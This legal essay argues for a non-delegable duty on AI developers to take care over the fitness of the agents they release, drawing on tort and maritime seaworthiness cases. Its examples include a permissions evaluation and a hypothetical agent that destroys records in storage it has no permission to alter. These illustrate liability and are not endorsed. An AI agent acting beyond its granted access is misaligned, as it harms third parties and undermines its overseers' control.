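# Should AI Developers Bear Non-Delegable Duties for the Fitness of Deployed Agents?

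## What would a non-delegable fitness duty be?

A non-delegable duty is a legal duty whose holder may hire others to do the work but stays liable if they do it carelessly. Employers owe their staff such a duty for the safety of the workplace. Companies that carry goods by sea owe one to cargo owners. They must take care to make the ship seaworthy (fit for the voyage), and they are liable for a repair yard's carelessness as well as their own.

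A comparable duty could apply to companies that build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Such a company may use outside firms or other AI systems for part of the training, testing or safety work, but it would be responsible for that work as if its own staff had done it.

A non-delegable fitness duty would be part of tort law, the law under which people who have been harmed sue for compensation. In common-law countries such as England, the United States and Australia, judges have made most of this law case by case.

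### Whose carelessness counts

The ordinary claim in tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. A primer for AI developers in Lawfare, an American legal publication, divides the claim into duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and did less than a reasonably careful person would have done. She must also show that the harm would not have happened without this lapse, that the two were closely enough connected, and that the harm is of a kind for which courts award damages. She must prove all this to be more likely than not.

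Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a company owes a duty of care in negligence to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. AI developers are therefore already exposed to negligence claims from strangers. But a developer that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, and normally only its own care matters.

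This matters as soon as someone else does the work. An independent contractor is a person or firm that takes on a job for a client, controls how to do it and is not the client's employee. As a general rule the client is not liable for the contractor's carelessness. A shop that chooses a reputable removal firm does not pay when the firm's van hits a cyclist. (It might pay if it had chosen the firm carelessly, but then it would be paying for its own mistake.)

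Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong because of the relationship with that person. Employers bear it for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and courts have extended it to relationships that closely resemble employment, but no further. The UK Supreme Court applied that limit in *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Barclays had required job applicants to see a self-employed doctor, and 126 of them alleged that he had sexually assaulted them during the examinations. The bank had arranged the appointments and chosen the questions for the doctor to answer, and two lower courts held it vicariously liable. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the doctor was in business on his own account. He had other patients, took a fee for each report and could turn work down. The court observed that much the same would be true of window cleaners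 or auditors.

A non-delegable duty is another way around the contractor rule. The leading modern English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for a contractor, so the education authority was not vicariously liable for them. The court held that, on the facts alleged, the authority still owed the girl a duty of its own to ensure that the lessons were carefully run, whoever ran them. In Lord Sumption's words, such a duty extends beyond being careful to "procuring the careful performance of work delegated to ...". A client under this duty is therefore liable if the contractor does the delegated work carelessly, even if the client had good reason to think the contractor competent.

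Under a non-delegable duty of care, the claimant must still prove that somebody was careless. The duty makes the defendant liable for the carelessness of more people but leaves the standard of care unchanged. People often confuse it with strict liability, which is liability for harm even where everyone involved took reasonable care. American courts impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the courts are reluctant to add to the list.

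In *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a builder working on a man's house cut carelessly into the wall shared with the neighbour's, and part of both houses collapsed. Lord Blackburn said the owner did not have to guarantee that the wall would come to no harm, but he did have to see that those doing the work used reasonable skill and care. He could not escape that responsibility by hiring a builder.

The difference can be hard for a defendant to see, because a company may pick a good contractor, check what can be checked and still be liable. Lady Hale accepted in *Woodland* that the defendant is liable "not because he has himself been at fault" but because its duty was to see that whoever did the work did it without fault. Lord Sumption called such duties exceptional because they depart from the usual principle that people are liable only for their own carelessness, and he worried about the exception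 "eating up the rule".

### The duty applied to AI agents

Unlike an ordinary language model, which produces text or images on request, an AI agent also acts. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes systems that take an open-ended goal, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan with outside tools such as browsers and spreadsheets, under only limited human supervision. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an instruction leaves the method almost entirely open, including which accounts and files the agent may access.

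The developer is the company that trains an AI model or turns it into an agent and releases it. The deployer is the business or person that uses the released agent for its own purposes. One company can be both, but the roles are often separate, and Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats developers and deployers as separate potential defendants. Herbosch also notes that the victim may be the deployer or someone else. A driver who chooses a self-driving car has some say over the risk, while a hospital patient may not know that an AI system is involved in their treatment.

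Before release, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model or agent can do or how it behaves. For instance, an evaluation of access permissions might give the agent a task in a copy of an office network, where the quickest way to finish is to change a folder it has no permission to change. The testers record whether the agent changes it anyway.

With these terms in place, the proposal fits into one sentence. **Before releasing an AI agent, a developer must see that the work of making it fit for its intended use meets the standard of reasonable care, whoever or whatever does that work, and the developer is liable for harm that results if the work falls short.**

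The sentence closely follows Lord Blackburn's formula. The developer promises only that care will be taken in making the agent fit, not that the agent is fit. This keeps the duty within the law of negligence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the best main basis for developer liability, although the literature has mostly preferred other regimes.

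The words "or whatever" are there because a developer may give the testing to another AI system. Vicarious liability does not help a victim in that case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed the point in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026). According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. However, a party that owes a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable when an AI system causes the harm that the party had to guard against, even if the party took care in deciding to use the system.

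That conclusion leaves unclear what carelessness means when no human did the work. The wording above addresses this by judging the work itself, which falls short if a careful human tester would not have left the gap. Whether courts would accept that answer is uncertain.

In the Taskforce's example, the non-delegable duty falls on the deployer, whereas the fitness duty would fall on the developer. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the example, in which a hospital trust buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability to an injured patient by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care that the trust itself took on. The trust owes its duty to someone in its care, while the fitness duty would protect people who have never heard of the developer.

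English courts would probably not find such a duty today. Apart from those about hazards on land and highways, the cases that the UK Supreme Court approved in *Woodland* mostly concern people in the defendant's charge, such as pupils and patients. The court also endorsed an earlier decision that a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the hospital was not treating the patient. A developer that hires a testing firm looks rather like that hospital. A legislature or a bold court would therefore have to create the fitness duty.

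### A skipped test

Suppose a developer builds an agent for office administration and hires a reputable testing firm to check that it respects its access permissions. An employee of the firm carelessly skips part of the test and marks it as passed. The firm's report looks complete, and the developer could not have noticed the gap. The developer releases the agent, and a deployer gives it a routine job clearing out old files. While doing this, the agent destroys business records in storage it has no permission to alter. The records belong to someone with no connection to the deployer, the developer or the testing firm. The skipped part of the test would have revealed the fault.

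For simplicity, the example assumes that the deployer did nothing careless and that the lost records count as property damage. The second assumption is open to argument, and it matters because courts protect property more readily than purely financial interests.

The table shows who has to compensate the stranger under each rule. It also includes a variant in which the firm runs the whole test with proper care, but no reasonable test would have caught the fault.

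| Rule | The tester skips part of the test | Everyone is careful, but the agent still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with the independent contractor rule | Not the developer, which took reasonable care itself | Nobody |
| Vicarious liability | The testing firm, for its employee, but not the developer | Nobody |
| Fitness duty | The developer, which may then try to recover the money from the testing firm | Nobody |
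| Strict liability | The developer | The developer |

The stranger's claim against the testing firm is weaker than it looks in the table. He would have to persuade a court that the firm owed him a duty of care, although it worked for the developer and had no dealings with him. He could argue that it did, because a permissions test is meant to prevent harm to outsiders. Even if he wins, the firm may be unable to pay. Lady Hale remarked in *Woodland* that large organisations may well outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. If the firm is insolvent and the developer owes nothing, the stranger bears the loss himself.

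If the developer had tested the agent in-house, the careless tester would have been its employee, and it would have been vicariously liable to the stranger for the same slip. A similar comparison was central to Lady Hale's reasoning. She imagined three girls hurt in carelessly run swimming lessons: one at a fee-paying school bound by contract, one at a state school with its own swimming staff, and one at a state school that had hired a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, only the third girl has no claim against her school, and Lady Hale thought an ordinary person would find this baffling. The analogy with AI is imperfect, since the girls had to attend school and do as they were told, while the stranger was never in the developer's charge. But he has just as little say in whether the developer tests its agents itself or pays someone else to do it.

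The fitness duty covers only losses caused by carelessness in the work of making the agent fit. If the skipped part of the test would not have caught the fault, the employee's carelessness did not cause the loss and the developer is not liable. The developer is also not liable if the employee runs someone over while driving to a meeting about the test, since Lord Sumption excluded negligence that is merely "collateral" to the delegated task.

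A developer that pays the stranger may be able to recover the money from the testing firm. Lord Blackburn expressly allowed a party with a non-delegable duty to take an indemnity from its contractor, meaning a promise to reimburse that party if the contractor's failure leads to a claim. A solvent testing firm that made this promise would ultimately bear the loss. If the firm is insolvent, the promise is worth little, and the duty mainly moves the loss from the stranger to the developer.

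The case for the duty depends on whether it is workable, whether it is fair, and how it would affect safety spending. For the duty to be workable, a judge would have to be able to say what fitness means for an agent that can attempt almost any office task, and whether someone's work on it fell short. Fairness is in question because the developer in the example pays for a mistake it could not have seen. As for safety spending, a developer that expects to pay for its contractors' mistakes may check their work more carefully, or it may buy insurance, collect indemnities and test no more than before.

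## Who answers when a contractor leaves a ship unseaworthy?

The fitness duty is modeled on the law on carrying goods by sea. The carrier is the party that contracts to carry the goods, usually the shipowner or a charterer (someone who hires the ship). For most of the nineteenth century, carriers were liable for an unfit ship even if everyone had been careful. The duty to take care over seaworthiness therefore began by reducing their liability, whereas the fitness duty would be a new burden for AI developers. Judges later disagreed about how far it reduced carriers' liability when a contractor was at fault.

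### An absolute promise

A ship is seaworthy if it and its crew, equipment and documents are fit for the particular voyage and cargo. English shipowners were making similar promises by 1531, when the owner of the *Cheritie* contracted to supply a strong, staunch ship and eleven able mariners (Girvin, 2017, *The Obligation of Seaworthiness*). Girvin's examples of unseaworthy ships from later cases include one that had rats but no cat and one whose master and chief engineer were habitual drunkards.

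In *Lyon v Mells* (1804), Lord Ellenborough held that a contract of carriage includes a promise that the ship is seaworthy, even if the carrier never said so. In *Steel v State Line* (1877), seawater came through a badly fastened porthole and damaged a cargo of wheat. Lord Blackburn said that carriers promised "that the ship should really be fit", not just that they would do their best to make it fit. A carrier was therefore liable for a defect it could not have found, even if it had inspected everything.

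However, carriers could contract out of this absolute promise, and during the nineteenth century they put ever wider exclusion clauses into their bills of lading, the documents that acknowledge receipt of the goods and record the terms of carriage. Cargo owners generally had to accept these clauses because the carriers had more bargaining power. The clauses left cargo owners with little protection, so they began to press for legislation. Lord Hamblen describes this history in the UK Supreme Court's *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021), known to shipping lawyers as *The CMA CGM Libra*, which concerned a container ship's faulty passage plan.

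### The Harter Act and whose diligence counts

American law contained the same absolute promise, which the US Supreme Court described in *The Southwark* (1903) as independent of the owner's knowledge or efforts. The United States was the first to legislate, with the Harter Act of 1893, a compromise between the two sides. Section 1, as the American judge Wolverton summarised it, barred carriers from using contracts to escape liability for negligence in loading, stowing, caring for or delivering goods. In return, section 3 freed an owner that had exercised "due diligence" to make the ship seaworthy from liability for errors in navigating or managing it. The phrase "due diligence" came from a model bill of lading that an international law-reform association had adopted in Liverpool in 1882. Australia and Canada copied the phrase into their own statutes in 1904 and 1910.

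The Harter Act did not define due diligence, so courts had to decide whose diligence counted. An English court was among the first to decide this, because some English bills of lading incorporated the American Act. In *Dobell v Steamship Rossmore* (1895), a ship's carpenter closed a porthole badly and seawater reached the cargo. The owner argued that it had done its part by appointing a competent man. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that the owner had to be diligent either in person or through the agents it employed to make the ship seaworthy.

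Two years later, in *The Colima*, Judge Brown of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York put the point more broadly. The *Colima*, a passenger and cargo steamer, capsized off Mexico in May 1895 with about 209 people on board. Only 29 or 30 survived. The ship was narrow for its depth and needed plenty of heavy cargo low in the hold. The people who loaded it mixed heavy and light goods on every deck below the top one, which made unloading easier at the ports along the way. They also stacked more than 40 tons of timber on the top deck. The company's superintendent knew nothing of this and believed the ship was properly loaded.

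Judge Brown held that the company had no defence under the Harter Act. The Act required "due diligence in the work itself", whether the owner did the work or delegated it. Otherwise, he reasoned, owners could escape all responsibility for seaworthiness by hiring reputable agents, even if those agents took no care.

Although the company was liable for other people's carelessness, it did not have to pay the claims in full. A separate statute limited the liability of an owner that was not personally involved in the fault, and Judge Brown applied it. The claimants had to share a fund of $23,846.58, which was the freight (the money earned for carriage) on the voyage.

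In 1901 the US Supreme Court followed *Dobell* in a case about port covers that the crew had not secured before sailing. It held that an owner does not show due diligence just by supplying a well-built and well-equipped ship. The owner's servants must also use the equipment diligently until the voyage begins. By then "due diligence" had a fairly settled meaning in England and the United States, at least where the careless person was the owner's employee. Judge Brown's formula was wide enough to include outside contractors, but no English case had yet tested whether it covered a repair yard.

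### The bargain in the Hague Rules

Ships and bills of lading cross borders, so both sides of the trade wanted common terms. After conferences at The Hague and Brussels, states agreed on the Hague Rules of 1924, a convention on bills of lading. More than 95 states have ratified these rules or the amended Hague-Visby version of 1968.

Article III rule 1 replaced the absolute promise with a duty of due diligence. The carrier must exercise it "before and at the beginning of the voyage" to make the ship seaworthy, to man, equip and supply it properly, and to make the holds fit for the cargo. In *Maxine Footwear* (1959) the Privy Council, which heard appeals from Canada and other countries, held that this period runs at least from the start of loading until the ship sails.

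Article IV rule 1 provides the matching defence. The carrier is liable for loss from unseaworthiness only if the cause was a lack of due diligence "on the part of the carrier". Once the cargo owner shows that unseaworthiness caused the loss, the carrier must prove due diligence. This reverses the ordinary burden of proof in negligence.

The burden of proof can decide a case by itself. *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the law on exercise of due diligence* (2009), an article by the marine insurer Gard, recounts *The Fjord Wind* (2000). A bearing in the ship's main engine failed a few hours after it left Argentina with soya beans. Similar bearings had failed repeatedly over the previous ten years, and the owners had consulted the engine builders each time, but nobody could find the cause. At the trial, the owners offered no evidence of what the builders had done to look for it. No one had identified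 a careless act, but the Court of Appeal held the carrier liable because it had not proved that everyone it was responsible for had been diligent.

Article III rule 8 stops carriers from returning to their old exclusion clauses. It voids any term that relieves the carrier of liability for negligence or for failing in its duties under the article, or that reduces this liability further than the Rules allow. Viscount Simonds later called the result an "irreducible minimum" of responsibility.

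In exchange, carriers were freed from the absolute promise. Under article IV rule 2(a), they are not liable for the negligence of the master or crew in navigating or managing the ship, even though they employ them. Article IV rule 5 capped damages at £100 per package or unit, unless the shipper had declared a higher value on the bill of lading. The American statute of 1936 set the cap at $500, which was the limit in the bills of lading in the House of Lords case *Midland Silicones, Ltd. v. Scruttons, Ltd* (1961). Cargo owners also have only one year to sue.

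The negotiators treated these terms as a package. Sir Norman Hill, who represented British shipowners, called article IV "the shipowners' clause" and article III the clause for the cargo interests, and he made clear that shipowners would reject a text without the familiar exceptions. He argued that carriers would charge more if they had to pay for negligent navigation, and he reported that cargo owners now agreed they could insure that risk more cheaply themselves. Hill spoke for one side, but a commentary presented in 1923 by the Belgian chairman, Louis Franck, similarly described the navigation exception as compensation for the carrier's liability for the care of the cargo.

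The carrier's exceptions also depend on the seaworthiness duty. In *Maxine Footwear*, crew members set the ship on fire while using an acetylene torch to thaw frozen pipes in port, and it eventually had to be scuttled. The carrier relied on the exceptions for fire and for errors in managing the ship. The Privy Council held that neither was available, because the duty to make the ship seaworthy is an "overriding obligation", and a carrier whose breach of it causes the loss cannot use the exceptions. If the crew had made the same mistake at sea, the carrier would probably have escaped liability. Carriers therefore have strong reason to want a narrow seaworthiness duty, and cargo owners a broad one.

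### What would a prudent owner have done?

Before a court considers diligence, it has to decide whether the ship was unseaworthy. The usual test comes from *McFadden v Blue Star Line* (1905), in which Channell J adopted a passage from Carver's treatise on carriage by sea. Under it, a ship is unseaworthy if a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have had it put right before sending the ship to sea.

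The test assumes that the imaginary owner knows about defects the real owner may not have known about, so a hidden crack in the hull makes a ship unseaworthy even if no inspection could have found it. Whether the carrier or anyone working for it should have found the crack is a separate question of due diligence. Under the old absolute promise, a carrier lost once the cargo owner had proved the defect and the damage it caused, but under the Hague Rules the carrier can still win on due diligence.

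A ship can be seaworthy without being perfect. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Hamblen noted that the standard depends on the vessel, the cargo, the voyage and the state of knowledge at the time, so it rises as shipbuilding, equipment and navigation improve. He also accepted that asking whether a prudent owner would have corrected the defect before departure does not work in every case. In *The Aquacharm* (1982), the master had loaded too much cargo for the ship to pass through the Panama Canal. Any prudent owner would have corrected that, but the ship was not unseaworthy, because the excess caused delay and expense but put nobody in danger. In borderline cases, a court therefore has to ask first whether the defect affects the ship's fitness to carry the goods safely.

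### The Muncaster Castle

Early in 1953 Lloyd's Register, which inspects and classifies ships, surveyed the cargo ship *Muncaster Castle* twice. Its surveyors needed to see the storm valves, which sit in the ship's drainage pipes and stop the sea from coming back up them. Someone had to remove the valve covers and bolt them back on afterwards.

The ship managers' marine superintendent gave this job to a reputable firm of ship repairers. After the inspection, one of the firm's fitters put the covers back but did not tighten the nuts evenly or firmly enough. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgment summaries, nobody could have discovered this by looking at the nuts or tapping them with a spanner. Ordinary good practice did not require anyone to watch a skilled fitter do such a simple task.

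The ship sailed to Australia, and by the time it reached Sydney the nuts had worked loose enough to let in water. It loaded cases of ox tongues there for London. It met heavy weather on the way home, seawater entered the hold, and 113 cases arrived damaged. The Riverstone Meat Company held the bill of lading, which incorporated the Australian version of the Hague Rules, and sued the ship's owner, the Lancashire Shipping Company.

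Riverstone eventually won £974 plus interest and costs. That is less than £9 a case, too little to reach the cap on damages, and the sum alone can hardly have justified three hearings. The case is valuable because so little was in dispute. The owner admitted that the ship was unseaworthy, and by the time of the appeals Riverstone accepted that only the fitter had been careless. The only remaining question was whether his carelessness counted as the carrier's. The owner was in the same position as the developer whose testing firm skips part of a test and hands over a report that looks complete.

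McNair J heard the case in 1958 and decided for the owner. According to the CML CMI Database, he rejected claims that the hold was badly designed and the cargo badly stowed. Riverstone also complained that the crew had failed to take soundings, which would have revealed the water in the hold. McNair J did not need to decide this point but was inclined to think the exception for managing the ship covered it. On the main issue, he relied on a 1927 decision by Wright J, *Angliss v P&O*, that a carrier is not liable for concealed bad work by the yard that built its ship. He feared that Riverstone's reading would bring back the absolute promise in all but rare cases.

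### The Court of Appeal: a careful owner hires experts

In 1959 Morris, Ormerod and Willmer LJJ upheld his decision. In their view the Hague Rules required the carrier to exercise due diligence, not to guarantee that everyone else had. Ocean-going ships are complex, and some work on them calls for skills that a shipping company does not have, so a careful owner hires a competent yard. The CML CMI Database records their view that an owner who does this is performing its duty, not delegating it.

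The judges said that to prove due diligence in a repair case, an owner would have to show that it had chosen a reputable contractor and that its own representative had supervised the work properly and diligently. The superintendent stood in the owner's place, so the owner would have been liable if he had been careless. It would also have been liable if the fitter had been its own employee.

The judges stopped there partly because of the consequences of going further. If a carrier had to answer for everyone who had worked carelessly on its ship, a company that bought an old vessel would be liable for bad workmanship in the original construction, every repair since, and every spare part. The careless person might be several subcontracts away, and the defect might be invisible to everyone else. The judges thought it absurd to read the Hague Rules in a way that made the duty almost impossible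 to discharge. They found support in *Angliss* and saw no difference in principle between building a ship and repairing it.

They also warned that the standard of care could rise. After this case, they said, it might no longer be good practice to let a fitter replace inspection covers unsupervised, and a future owner might have to prove more. On this approach, courts would gradually require more of owners after such accidents, but the cargo owner in the first case of each kind would bear the loss.

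### The House of Lords: the work defines the duty

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, unanimously reversed the decision in December 1960. The judges held that the carrier's duty covers the work of making the ship seaworthy, whether employees or independent contractors do it. Lord Radcliffe explained: "It is the work itself that delimits the area of the obligation". Once a cargo owner has shown that unseaworthiness caused the damage, the carrier must prove that everyone doing this work for it was diligent, including contractors and their employees.

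This formula also answered the Court of Appeal's point about a chain of liability. The carrier is responsible only for work that people do on its behalf to make the ship ready. *Angliss* could therefore stand, because the original builders finish before the ship comes into the carrier's hands, whereas repairers work on a ship the carrier already has. Lord Radcliffe accepted that in every case there is a point beyond which bad work is no longer the work of the carrier's agents. Beyond that point, the carrier and those working for it need only inspect with skill and care.

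Lord Keith described the duty as personal and inescapable. If competent repairers, or subcontractors they hire, fail to use due diligence, the carrier itself has failed. He based this on the carrier's own statutory obligation, not on vicarious liability.

The judges approved a remark from a 1939 case, *Smith, Hogg v Black Sea and Baltic*, that the change from an absolute duty to due diligence was "more apparent than real". If a ship is unseaworthy, somebody working on it has usually been careless. The carrier is still protected from liability for the rare latent defect that no reasonable care by anyone working on the ship would have revealed.

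### Which court read the words better?

The Court of Appeal had the better argument on grammar. The defence in article IV depends on due diligence "on the part of the carrier", and in ordinary English an owner that hires a good yard and supervises it sensibly has been diligent. Lord Radcliffe came close to conceding this, since according to the CML CMI Database he did not find it easy to choose between the two readings on the words alone. Riverstone's reading strained the grammar because it measured the carrier's diligence by acts that were not legally the carrier's. But the owner's reading was also flawed, because it changed a duty to make the ship seaworthy into a duty to see that someone else made it seaworthy.

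The neighbouring provisions support both readings. Article IV rule 2(q), a general exception for causes without fault, mentions the carrier's "agents or servants", which suggests that the drafters meant something narrower when they wrote only "the carrier". But the exception for fire depends on the carrier's "actual fault or privity", which means personal fault or knowledge, and the drafters did not use that phrase for seaworthiness. The Court of Appeal did not read "the carrier" literally. It accepted that a carrier answers for its employees and for an outside superintendent, although article IV rule 1 mentions neither, so it needed a reason from outside the text to exclude the repairers.

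The Lords looked to the phrase's history for the missing guidance. The drafters had taken it from the Harter Act and its successors without defining it, so they presumably wanted it to keep the meaning that courts had already given it in *Dobell* and *The Colima*. The Lords also stressed that courts in different countries should read an international convention in the same way. Otherwise, the outcome of a claim over the same loose nuts could depend on whether the cargo owner sued in London or New York.

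This argument has weaknesses. As the Court of Appeal pointed out, the careless person in many of the older cases worked for the shipowner. The carpenter in *Dobell* did, and so did the officers who directed the loading of the *Colima*. In 1937, in *Paterson Steamships v Robin Hood Mills*, the Privy Council dealt with a careless compass adjuster, whom the Lords treated as an independent contractor, but that decision came too late to show what the drafters had in mind in 1924.

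Willmer LJ objected that under the Harter Act the absolute promise of a seaworthy ship survived, and due diligence was only the condition for using the additional exemptions. Under the Hague Rules, due diligence is the whole of the seaworthiness duty. A court might reasonably read the phrase more strictly when it is a condition for extra exemptions than when it sets the basic liability. The Lords replied that this difference could not change what the words meant.

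The Lords have a better reply in Judge Brown's opinion. He believed, wrongly in the view of later courts, that the Harter Act had replaced the absolute promise with "a warranty only of diligence". He therefore read the phrase as setting the basic duty, as it does in the Hague Rules, and he still extended it to everyone to whom the owner had committed the work. The wording allows either reading, but the history makes the Lords' reading more convincing.

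### Which court had the better policy?

The policy argument for the Lords' decision is clearer. Willmer LJ himself observed that the ship's own engineering crew could have put the covers back. If one of them had left the nuts loose, even the Court of Appeal would have held the owner liable. Its rule therefore made Riverstone's claim depend on who had refitted the covers, which a meat company could neither know nor influence. Lady Hale made a similar point in *Woodland* about the girl whose school had hired an outside swimming teacher.

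The Court of Appeal's distinction between performing a duty and delegating it would also have been hard to apply. The court thought a carrier could be liable for independent stevedores, because loading cargo is part of a carrier's ordinary business, but not for repairers, because repair is specialist work. Tightening a nut could count as either. The Court of Appeal judges declined to formulate a general test. The Lords doubted that a workable one existed, because they could find no criterion for distinguishing one contractor or kind of repair from another, so they preferred a single rule for all the work.

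Judge Brown's fear that shipowners would escape all responsibility was exaggerated, at least as a criticism of the Court of Appeal's version. A shipowner that chose a contractor badly or supervised carelessly would still have lost. Shipowners would have escaped liability only for bad work that a competent superintendent missed. But cargo owners need someone else to be liable for those mistakes, since the absolute promise that used to cover them has gone.

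The best policy argument against the Lords' decision is that a careful owner could have done little more ("not very much", in Gard's words), and whether it is just to make the owner pay anyway is debatable. The Court of Appeal's other main worry, an endless chain of liability, is less persuasive once the duty covers only work done for the carrier on a ship it already has.

The history of the phrase "due diligence" does not help a court considering AI developers, because no convention or statute defines their duties in similar words. The Lords' policy reasons carry over more easily. A stranger who loses records to a badly tested agent knows as little about the developer's staffing as Riverstone knew about the fitter. But the carriers on whom the Lords imposed this duty already had a cap on damages and an exemption for their crews' mistakes at sea, and the proposed fitness duty gives developers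 neither protection.

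## Where does a carrier's responsibility for other people's work end?

The carrier in *The Muncaster Castle* was liable for the nuts the fitter left loose because the fitter was doing the carrier's work on a ship the carrier already had. Many others affect whether a ship is fit for its voyage, including the yard that built it, the factories that made its parts and the customers who pack its containers, and courts have had to decide which of them the carrier answers for. They often use the word "orbit" for the sphere of control within which the carrier is responsible for work on the ship or cargo.

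### Before the ship or cargo reaches the carrier

In *W. Angliss v Peninsular and Oriental Steam Navigation Co* (1927), Wright J gave several reasons for not holding the carrier liable for shipbuilders' hidden bad work. He pointed out that a carrier may have chartered its ship, or bought it years after the yard finished it, and then nobody could call the builders the carrier's agents. He thought it illogical to treat a carrier more harshly because it had ordered the ship directly from the yard. He also feared that liability for the builders would lead to liability for the steelworks and the makers of castings and pumps, an "almost unlimited retrogression".

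The first reason is open to question, because a company that orders a new ship chooses the yard and can send inspectors there, which the buyer of an old ship cannot do. But Wright J's rule at least treats cargo owners alike. If two ships have the same hidden crack, the cargo owners' rights do not depend on how each carrier acquired its ship.

The carrier still has to inspect what it takes over, and Lord Radcliffe said that it must put right anything "fairly discoverable". Carey (2026) notes in *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that a carrier that blames a hidden defect must show that surveyors examined the ship carefully and found nothing.

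In *The Happy Ranger* (2006), a large cylinder part was damaged during loading in Italy. A crane hook was brittle and did not meet its specification, and nobody had carried out the required test on it. The defect was hidden, or latent, but the carrier was still in breach of its duty. The UK Supreme Court later cited the case for the rule that a carrier may be liable for an earlier defect if reasonable care would reveal it once the ship is under the carrier's control. So a carrier cannot rely on a visual inspection when only a test would find that kind of defect.

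The same reasoning applies to cargo. In *The Kapitan Sakharov* (2000), a shipper had packed undeclared dangerous goods in a container. The goods made the ship unseaworthy, but the Court of Appeal held that the carrier had exercised due diligence because nothing had alerted it to the danger. Auld LJ said that people who make, pack and ship containers are "plainly not carrying out any part of the carrier's function".

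### What the work is for

Some careless work falls outside the duty even though it happens on a ship the carrier controls. In *The Apostolis* (1997), fire damaged a cargo of raw cotton, and the trial judge blamed sparks from welding above the hold. The Court of Appeal thought a stevedore's cigarette was as likely a cause. It also held that the welding had not made the ship unseaworthy. The welders were not preparing the ship for sea, so their work was merely an activity on board.

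Carey mentions another case, in which stevedores stole a brass plate from a storm valve and seawater damaged the cargo. The carrier escaped liability under the general exception for causes without fault, because the theft was outside the course of the stevedores' employment. Water also entered the *Muncaster Castle* through its storm valves, but in that case the fitter was doing a job the carrier had given him and did it badly.

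Carriers may have a similar argument about stock parts. The marine insurer Gard reports advice that much may depend on whether a contractor works for one particular ship or for the shipping industry in general. If a company makes navigation equipment for stock and a faulty unit ends up on a carrier's ship, the argument is that the carrier only had to choose a reputable supplier and is not responsible for carelessness in the factory. Gard described this argument as untested in court.

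The argument fits the cases fairly well. Lord Radcliffe made carriers responsible for people they had "implicated" in the work of making the ship seaworthy, and it is hard to describe a factory worker who has never heard of the ship as implicated in that work. Wright J's worry about pumps and castings also supports the argument. But the Lords refused to sort contractors into different classes, and many products fall between the two types. For example, a manufacturer might sell a standard radar and then send an engineer to adjust it for the ship. The adjustment looks like work for the carrier, even if making the radar does not.

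A manufacturer can fall within the carrier's orbit. In *The CMA CGM Libra*, the UK Supreme Court gave engine manufacturers' work on a ship's main engine as an example of specialist work for which the carrier remains responsible. The same company may therefore be outside the orbit when it builds an engine but inside it when the shipowner calls it back to deal with a fault.

### An engine nobody could explain

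The bearings in the *Fjord Wind*'s main engine kept failing, and each time the shipowners had consulted the manufacturer, MAN. Shortly after the ship loaded soya beans in July 1990, another bearing failed. Repairs would have taken months, so the cargo owners had the beans moved to another ship and sued for the cost.

The previous failure had occurred about 17 months before the voyage. According to *Guidance for owners on issue of due diligence (case comment)*, published by the UK P&I Club, a mutual insurer of shipowners, MAN supervised an overhaul meant to remove every possible cause. The bearing failed anyway, and a further investigation after the breakdown also found no explanation.

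The Court of Appeal concluded that the ship was unseaworthy when it left the loading port, without needing to know the cause of the crankpin failure. Such a failure can be catastrophic. The owners then had to prove that both they and MAN had exercised due diligence.

According to Gard, nothing suggested that MAN's work had been inadequate, and the owners were not at fault for relying on MAN without bringing in independent experts. But Moore-Bick J, the trial judge, held that since the cause was unknown, the owners could win only by showing that neither they nor MAN had overlooked any line of enquiry that competent experts would have pursued. The owners brought no evidence from MAN about what it had investigated and why, and did not explain the omission.

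The Court of Appeal agreed that this was fatal. Clarke LJ asked whether the owners had proved that MAN's investigation was as thorough as one could reasonably expect. He added that "the more serious the possible consequences", the greater the effort needed to find the cause and remove it.

This is harsh on an owner whose contractor keeps poor records or refuses to help. A manufacturer may also be reluctant to give evidence that could expose its own mistakes. But the owner can ask for records and cooperation when it hires the manufacturer, whereas the cargo owner has no dealings with the manufacturer. The decision also does not impose strict liability, because the owners could have won without finding the cause if they had proved that competent people had looked for it properly.

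### A warning missing from the chart

In *The CMA CGM Libra* (2021), the ship's own officers were careless. The owners argued that navigation was the master's responsibility, not the carrier's, provided that the carrier had hired a competent master and given him what he needed.

A passage plan sets out a ship's intended route and the dangers along it. Guidelines adopted in 1999 by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, call for officers to gather the relevant information and draw up a detailed plan from berth to berth before departure. During the voyage, they carry out the plan and monitor the ship's progress against it.

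The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* left Xiamen in China for Hong Kong on 18 May 2011. It had on board an official notice warning that many parts of the port and its approaches were shallower than the chart showed. The notice also gave a minimum depth of 14 metres in the fairway, the channel marked by buoys. A prudent mariner reading both statements would have concluded that it was safe to navigate inside the fairway but not outside it. The officers did not include the warning in the passage plan or mark it on the chart they were using. On the way out, the master decided to leave the fairway, and the ship ran aground on a shoal that the chart did not show.

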